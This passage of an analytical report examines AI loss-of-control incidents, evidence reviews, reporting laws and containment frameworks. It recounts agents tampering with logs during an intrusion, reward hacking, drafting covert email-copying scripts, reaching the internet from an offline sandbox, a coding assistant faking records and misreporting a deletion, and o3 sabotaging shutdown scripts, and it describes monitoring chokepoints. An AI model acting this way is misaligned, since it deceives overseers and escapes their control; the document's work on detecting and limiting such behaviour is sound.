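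In another disclosure, on November 18, OpenAI described an agent that lost its working memory of a task when its context was reset. The agent then wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might stem from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The event caused no harm, so it can't be scored on a logarithmic scale of harm, but an investigator would still want to understand it before trusting the agent with email.

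In the table, "unclear" marks figures that the accounts cited here don't give.

| Incident | Known harm | Time to detection | Time to containment | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database deletion, 2025 | Loss of a live database | Unclear | Unclear, but easy to stop | Deviation |
| Operator's purchase, 2025 | $31.43 | A few minutes | Unclear, but easy to stop | Deviation |
| Amazon outage, December 2025 | 13 hours without service, cost unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Almost certainly deviation |
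| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Code on 41 servers, stolen credentials and private code, cost unclear | 8 days from entry to alert | 1 day to the first measures, 10 days to the last known version | Deviation by severity, roughly bounded by persistence |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | None found | Unclear | Within an hour of detection | Deviation |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | Private data read, records deleted, malicious package installed, cost unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Deviation on the known harm |
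| Anthropic's October disclosure | Minimal, according to Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Deviation |
| OpenAI's November disclosure | None | Unclear | The scripts never ran | Deviation at most |

Every incident is classed as a deviation based on its severity, although they range from an unwanted grocery order to an attack by hundreds of agents. The times would distinguish them better, but most are missing.

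### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counts incidents that people report publicly on the social network X. The UK AI Security Institute funds the project. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, almost double June's total, and more than 1,600 for the year to late August.

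The article gives examples of what the Observatory counts but no formal definition. The examples include AI systems that lie, ignore instructions, get around requirements for human approval, pretend to be the person in charge, or imitate a user's writing style to grant themselves consent. This range is about as broad as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's. Most of the incidents did no significant harm, so nearly all of them would be deviations on the Apollo scale, and Apollo Research would not call them loss of control.

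The Observatory also seems to use "severe" differently, to describe how a system behaved rather than how much harm it caused. Its researchers say that a growing proportion of incidents show more severe signs of deception and of behaviour that conflicts with what users intended. By that measure, an agent that forged a user's consent to buy a $5 sandwich could rank above one that misread an order and wasted $5,000.

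The count has fluctuated. Hindustan Times reports an average of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If July's count was almost double June's, there were only about five a day in June, so the rate roughly halved between March and June and then doubled. AI capabilities did not halve that spring, so something else must explain much of the change.

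The rise may be due to greater use of agents. If people give agents twice as many tasks and the agents fail at the same rate, the number of incidents doubles. Greater attention may also have led people to report more incidents. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and 23 of the 30 days to August 7 fell on or after that date. Someone whose agent ignored an instruction might have let it pass in June but posted a screenshot in late July. Daily figures could test this second explanation, because publicity about the break-in can't explain a rise that began before July 16.

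A rise in the share of cases that are severe is more informative than a rise in the total, since heavier use alone would increase mild and severe cases together. But people who have just read about deceptive agents may be more likely to notice deception and post about it, which could still distort the share.

The method also misses serious cases. The message board at OpenAI was active for about two months before the public heard of it, and no user could have posted about it on X. The Observatory's researchers caution that their figures give only a partial picture. Their count can help find new kinds of misbehaviour in products that many people use, but without an estimate of how many tasks agents perform, it can't show how often they misbehave.

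### What the experimental evidence supports

Incidents show that something has happened at least once, while experiments can show whether it happens under known conditions. In the most systematic review of the experiments, published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible".

Three authors independently rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote. The final ratings differ between the eight properties.

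| Property | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | It has the most evidence, with seven assessments, but artificial prompts may explain some of the behaviour |
| Reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the trainers didn't intend) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but rates are low and the conditions are unnatural |
| Agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation | Weakly plausible | There are few studies, narrow experiments or both |
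| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its situation) | Weakly implausible | The soundest study found evidence against it, and memorisation may explain the positive results |

No study did well on the third question, whether its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues note that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a responsible researcher can't let a model try to escape onto the real internet. They also chose some studies for their influence, which probably favours striking results. Given that selection, one would expect a stronger verdict than "weakly plausible".

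The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the 2026 incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion supplies some of what the experiments lacked, since it involved real companies and real consequences, and investigators could read roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It is strong evidence that reward hacking can lead to serious unauthorised actions. The tampering with logs is also relevant to strategic deception, and the agents' efforts to work out how the scorer would judge them suggest some awareness of their situation. The intrusion provides almost no evidence about autonomous replication, because OpenAI started the agents itself.

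The conditions were still unusual. OpenAI had weakened the safeguards and allowed the models far more reasoning than its customers get, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Forlini reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 percent of the benchmark. An agent with an easy task and a short time limit might never have behaved this way. Anthropic's October cases are better evidence about ordinary use, though their effects were much smaller.

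A repeat of the review with the systems of 2026 would probably raise its verdict on reward hacking first.

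## What the degrees change in reporting and emergency planning

Stix and colleagues suggest that the three degrees may call for different responses. People can stop a deviation easily, so most of the work is recording what happened and checking whether the same fault could do more damage elsewhere. Bounded loss of control calls for containment and recovery plans that people have practised, because hospital staff who have never worked without their computers will struggle if they have to switch them off. Strict loss of control leaves nobody to carry out a recovery plan, so only prevention helps.

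These tasks overlap in practice, because nobody knows at the start which degree an event will reach. Deleting copies of a runaway agent may limit a bounded event or prevent a strict one, and the work is the same in both cases. The degrees are more useful beforehand, when a government decides what to prepare for. It can plan its own recovery from a blackout, but Stix and colleagues point out that strict loss of control could begin in one country and would affect all of them. Each government therefore has its own interest in other countries' safeguards.

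The right response to a deviation is less clear. Stix and colleagues leave open which deviations are warning shots and what response those should trigger. Until researchers know more, a company could at least have an engineer study every case in which an agent got around a safeguard, however little harm resulted.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives two examples: harm from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and harm from losing control of an agent. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets up a similar system with a shorter deadline, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

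| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

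The EU Code of Practice uses another term, "serious incident". A company that operates in all three places must check the same event against three sets of rules, none of which refers to Apollo's degrees.

Most deviations fall outside the two state laws. OpenAI, for example, would not have had to report the unwanted egg purchase. The laws are meant for cases such as a bounded event in which a developer loses control of an agent and people get hurt. But only frontier developers have a duty to report, so an electricity company that bought an agent and lost control of it would not have to report the event under either law.

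The amended RAISE Act also covers some events that do no harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a critical safety incident can consist of a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Such an event could be harmless, and so rank at the bottom of the Apollo scale, but a report of it may be among the most useful the state receives.

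The clause is also limited to models that deceive their developer. It doesn't apply if an agent lies to a customer who is trying to stop it, although that behaviour could be a warning about how the agent would treat its developer.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tampered with the logs of their own actions, so they might have met this definition. The test was designed to measure how well they could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that this sort of behaviour is to be expected in a test with some safeguards switched off.

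The usefulness of a reporting deadline depends on the date it is counted from. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20. Counting from then, a report would have been due on July 23 under New York's deadline and August 4 under California's, both after the attack had ended. Counting from the monitoring alert of June 27, New York's deadline would have fallen on June 30, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and California's on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

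It is doubtful whether the June alert would have counted, because staff had seen a message board and forbidden internet access but no harm. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which predates the amendment, describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The reporting period would therefore begin before the developer is certain, but this wouldn't help if the on-call staff believed nothing serious was happening.

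A report to New York must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher. Asking about internal use is useful because most of the July activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. It would also help to ask how long the developer took to notice the problem and how long it took to stop the system.

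Reporting deadlines can do little about strict loss of control. In the *AI 2027* scenario, most people die within hours of the chemical spray, so even a 24-hour deadline would pass after the catastrophe. Rules that apply before any incident matter more. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, SB 53 requires developers to send the state an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. That interval is long compared with July's events, in which agents went from the open internet to Hugging Face's production systems in three days.

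### RAND's proposals for an emergency

A report is useful only if someone knows what to do with it. In their work for RAND, Somani and colleagues divide their proposals into detection, escalation and containment.

They observe that governments rely for detection mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few checks by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and anyone can modify an openly released model without telling its developer. They recommend standard benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, more information sharing, and tracking of computing resources. Tracking might reveal an agent renting servers for copies of itself, but not one misusing servers its owner already pays for.

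Developers would write escalation protocols that specify who must act on a warning, and would practise them regularly. Governments would consider mandatory reporting and would protect employees who disclose a risk. OpenAI's on-call staff set aside an alert in June 2026. An escalation protocol could have required them to stop any test in which agents reached the internet without permission, and to investigate afterwards.

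Such a rule would sometimes interrupt harmless tests. If each false alarm wastes a day of computing worth $100,000, 50 false alarms a year would cost $5 million. That is a lot for a small company but not for one of the largest AI developers. The rule could be stricter for models with stronger hacking abilities.

Somani and colleagues want fast, flexible containment measures. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but say they may not be enough, and recommend more research on containment and stronger protection of model weights. Their advice is sensible for both bounded and strict loss of control, but it is quite general and doesn't specify who may order a company to shut down a model, or who would pay for the lost business if the order was a mistake. An official could easily lose a day working that out during an emergency.

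### Seven warning indicators

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes watching for loss of control the way intelligence agencies watch for war. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes indicators from indications. An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest people are losing control, and an indication is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. An army massing at a border would be an indicator of an invasion, and a satellite photograph of its tanks there would be an indication.

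They propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal while appearing aligned
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable users
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment during use

Unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permission can reveal that an agent is acquiring resources. Scheming is harder to establish, because the evidence includes missing or inconsistent reasoning, which a model may also produce when it is not scheming.

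One of their indications comes from Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. It told models that their environment might shut down before they had finished a task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common, which suggests that confusion about which instruction mattered more was part of the problem, but some models still sabotaged the script.

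Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the indications into a warning scale.

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
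| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work, and there is harm at scale |

These levels complement the Apollo scale, which puts everything below $1.4 billion into one degree. Most of the levels distinguish between events that have done little damage. But Level 5 seems to include both bounded and strict loss of control, so it doesn't help decide whether recovery is still possible.

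The levels are hard to apply consistently because they mix how common a behaviour is with how bad a single case is. For example, a coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it also created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. They attribute three indicators to it (deception, self-preservation and scheming) and describe it as hiding its mistake. The case matches everything listed for level 4 except widespread incidents. But they also call it isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2.

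Their reading of the assistant's motives is also open to doubt. The assistant may have invented the records to hide the deletion, or to fill an empty table so that the software's automatic checks would pass. Language models also make false claims without any plan to deceive.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that AI systems may already be widely used by the time anyone declares level 4, and may act too fast for people to respond. If so, governments should tie their preparations to levels 2 and 3 and not wait for level 4.

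### What outsiders can see

Developers have the best evidence about their own systems but may be reluctant to share it. Bollinger and colleagues therefore ask what an independent group could detect from public information. They identified 12 observable traces from the literature and interviews with 14 experts, and rated each on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

Only two traces received a high rating on both. The first is transcripts that users publish, which the Loss of Control Observatory already collects. The second is output disproportionate to the task, such as an agent using the methods of a government hacking unit to tidy a spreadsheet. Round-the-clock activity at inhuman speed is a weak sign because it is easy to mimic.

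Bollinger and colleagues' experts had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models. An escaped agent that depends on such a model must contact one of these companies each time it reasons about what to do next. Bollinger's team calls this the inference chokepoint, where inference means running a trained model.

They claim that outsiders can monitor it without privileged access. That seems optimistic, because they rate its feasibility as only medium and acknowledge that only the cloud companies can see the traffic. Detecting an agent that copies itself across servers is even harder. They rate its feasibility as low, or high if regulators can access private data. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computers would largely escape both methods.

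Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that an institution legitimately deploys but that then exceeds its intended role. They recommend giving more attention to the second for now, because AI systems already have the capabilities it requires. The evidence for the second also differs, since budgets, procurement records and regulatory filings may show that an organisation is handing over work without ever having publicly decided to.

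They propose an international monitoring body independent of AI developers and say philanthropists could fund it now. The body would complement the developers' own monitoring but could not replace it, because outsiders could not have seen the message board inside OpenAI.

### Limiting what a system can do

Warnings may come too late, so Stix and colleagues also want to limit how much damage a system could do if it failed. They focus on the system's surroundings because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could cause loss of control, or how advanced they would have to be. A company can, for example, refuse to give an agent the password to its bank account without settling that question.

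The framework has three parts. The deployment context is where an organisation uses the system and for what job. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a very different context from one that selects targets, though both are in the military. Affordances are the means of acting available to the system, such as an internet connection or an email account. Permissions are what it may do with them. For example, a system might have access to a social media site but only be allowed to read it.

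Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction there could do severe harm and spread before people have time to respond. They would reject a few uses, including direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. For other uses, they recommend giving the system only the affordances and permissions its task requires. In their example, an agent that manages an inbox may archive emails but not delete them, because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can reverse it.

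An electricity company could apply the framework to an agent it wants to use to forecast tomorrow's demand and plan which power stations should run. The context is high-stakes because the grid is critical infrastructure and failures can spread quickly, even though planning is less dangerous than operating the grid.

| Proposed affordance | Does the task require it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and weather data | Yes | The agent may read the data but not change it |
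| Planning software | Yes | The agent may draft a plan, and an engineer approves it |
| Internet access | No, because the company can import the forecasts | Refuse |
| Email to the power stations | No, because the engineer can send the plan | Refuse |
| Connection to the grid controls | No | Refuse |

If the agent now has the wrong goal, for example keeping costs down even when homes lose power, it can still write a bad plan. But the engineer can reject the plan, and the agent can't carry it out without her. The company should also check what else uses the plan. If a second agent automatically buys fuel based on the draft, a mistake could cost money before the engineer has read the draft.

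Limits on an agent's permissions can also determine which degree an event could reach. To price the blackout scenario, Stix and colleagues value each megawatt-hour of electricity that people go without at $10,000 to $15,000. At the lower value, a blackout reaches the $1.4 billion threshold after 140,000 megawatt-hours. An agent that could cut off 10,000 megawatts would reach it in 14 hours. An agent that could cut off 1,000 megawatts would need almost six days, and one limited to 50 megawatts would need nearly four months, by which time someone would surely have switched it off. This calculation leaves out deaths, which could make a much shorter blackout a disaster.

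### Why the limits may erode

The limits that make the agent safer also make it less useful. Stix and colleagues expect companies and governments to relax these limits as AI systems improve, because broader permissions will bring larger profits or a military advantage. Competition adds to the pressure to relax them, especially if people believe the first to automate will win the whole market.

The electricity company might first let the agent make adjustments of up to 50 megawatts, because wind power changes faster than an engineer can approve new plans. The adjustments work well for a year. A rival then lets its agent run the whole grid and cuts its prices, so the company raises its own agent's limit. Nobody has made an obviously reckless decision, but the company now depends on an agent it originally considered too risky to connect to the controls.

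A limit can also be weaker than it looks. If the company caps each adjustment at 50 megawatts but not the total, the agent can make 20 adjustments in a row and cut off 1,000 megawatts.

Stix and colleagues add that advanced systems may persuade people to give them more permissions, or get around the limits by themselves. OpenAI's agents have already done the latter in a mild form, when they found a way onto the internet from an environment meant to keep them offline. A company that relied only on its written list of permissions would not have known that its agents had more access than the list showed.

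### The state of vulnerability

From this expected erosion, Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably face bounded or strict loss of control at some point. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI capabilities that could undermine control will continue to improve.
2. Economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use these systems in high-stakes contexts, with broad affordances and permissions.
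3. Society will therefore reach a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause loss of control if something goes wrong.
4. In this state, a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control, either at once or later. The malfunction may or may not involve misalignment.
5. It is very unlikely that no such malfunction will ever happen.

They compare the state of vulnerability to a powder keg and the malfunction to a spark. People may create the vulnerability by taking risks to keep up with competitors, or an AI system may create it by acquiring access that nobody meant to give it.

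The first two steps are plausible but not certain. Laws could keep AI systems out of some high-stakes contexts for a long time, as safety rules have done with other profitable technologies. The fifth step is strong if it means only that complex software will eventually fail somehow.

The fourth step is the weakest. Most malfunctions are small, and an agent that controls a power grid may misspell a street name without putting the grid at risk. The argument by Stix and colleagues requires the right kind of malfunction, in the right system, that people fail to stop in time. They could reply that a state of vulnerability is defined as one in which a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control. It would then be less obvious that society will reach that state, because good safeguards would prevent it.

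The same problem affects their idea of suspended loss of control. They allow for two outcomes after society enters a state of vulnerability. Either no malfunction ever happens and control is never lost, or loss of control occurs, immediately or after a delay. Loss of control is suspended during the delay, when an AI system might be quietly accumulating resources, for example, or safeguards might be holding it back.

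If the safeguards hold forever, though, loss of control never occurs. This case doesn't fit the first outcome, because there was a malfunction, or the second, because the malfunction didn't lead to loss of control. Yet it is the result Stix and colleagues recommend when they call for keeping loss of control in "perennial suspension" through threat modelling, rules on acceptable uses, emergency plans, tests before deployment, technical controls and constant monitoring. Their argument would be clearer with a third outcome in which something goes wrong and people contain it.

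The word "suspended" is still useful to an official who has to act without knowing the outcome. If an agent has copied itself to an unknown server and done nothing since, it is safer to treat it as a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet than as harmless. Stix and colleagues point out that any change to the system or its permissions changes the risk, so an agent that has been safe for a year may need a new assessment after a software update.

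### How quickly a small risk adds up

Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but they conclude that every deployment is "a roll of the dice" unless the chance of a malfunction is zero. Repeated rolls eventually produce a six because the chance is the same each time, whereas the chance of a malfunction could fall from one deployment to the next.

If the chance of loss of control is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is

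1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A constant risk of 1 percent a year gives a cumulative risk of about 40 percent over 50 years and 63 percent over 100. If the yearly risk changes, the cumulative risk is 1 minus the product of the chances of getting through each year safely.

| Yearly risk | Chance of at least one event in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1 percent every year | About 40 percent |
| 1 percent at first, then half as much each year | About 2 percent |
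| 0.1 percent at first, then 10 percent higher each year | About 70 percent |
| Either 0 or 2 percent every year, with equal probability | About 32 percent |

In the second row, the risk never reaches zero, but the total stays at about 2 percent however long society waits. The argument that loss of control is likely therefore depends on the risk not falling too quickly, as well as never disappearing. In the third row, the risk starts at a tenth of its level in the first but ends up much more dangerous because it grows.

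The risk could fall if engineers learn from deviations and improve their safeguards faster than AI systems improve, or rise if competition weakens the safeguards while the systems become more capable. The second row is probably too hopeful, because halving the risk every year for decades would be remarkable for any technology, but nobody yet has good evidence for any particular rate.

The last row shows the effect of not knowing the risk. The average risk is 1 percent a year, as in the first row, but the total is lower because the true risk may be zero, in which case an event will never happen.

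The degrees matter here because the argument covers both bounded and strict loss of control. A bounded event may cost as little as $1.4 billion, and it would not be surprising if an AI system caused one in the next 50 years. That is little evidence about the risk of extinction. If the yearly risk of a bounded event were 1 percent, and strict loss of control were a hundred times less likely, its chance of happening within 50 years would be about 0.5 percent. That chance would still justify a great deal of spending on prevention, but it would not make strict loss of control likely.

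### Whether there has to be a malfunction

The premise that loss of control requires a malfunction is also doubtful. Stix and colleagues include misuse only as a possible cause of malfunction, but people could lose control without any malfunction in at least three ways.

The first is deliberate release. Suppose a criminal instructs an agent to copy itself to as many computers as possible and to resist deletion, and it does. The agent is doing what its user wants, and its software has not malfunctioned. One could call the agent misaligned because its developer never intended this, but that reason would not apply if the criminal had trained it himself.

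People can also become dependent on a system that works well. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which describes both deliberate release and growing dependence on automation as routes to loss of control. If the electricity company dismisses all the engineers who could run the grid by hand, it may be unable to switch off its agent, even if the agent has never made a mistake.

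Finally, systems that each work correctly can fail together. Two neighbouring power companies might instruct their agents to import electricity whenever supplies are short. On a cold evening, each agent tries to import from the other's region, neither has started its reserve power stations, and both regions lose power.

Stix and colleagues could widen "malfunction" to include every unwanted outcome. The claim would then be true, but nearly by definition, and it would no longer help anyone find the cause of an event.

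Dropping the premise makes their conclusion more likely, since it adds ways to lose control. It also changes which safeguards people need. Better alignment would do little to stop the criminal, and more reliable software would not bring back the engineers. Limiting the agent's permissions would still help the electricity company, whether the agent has the wrong goal, the software has a fault or an intruder is giving the orders. To deal with dependence, the company would also have to keep enough trained staff to run the grid without the agent, and have them practise doing it.
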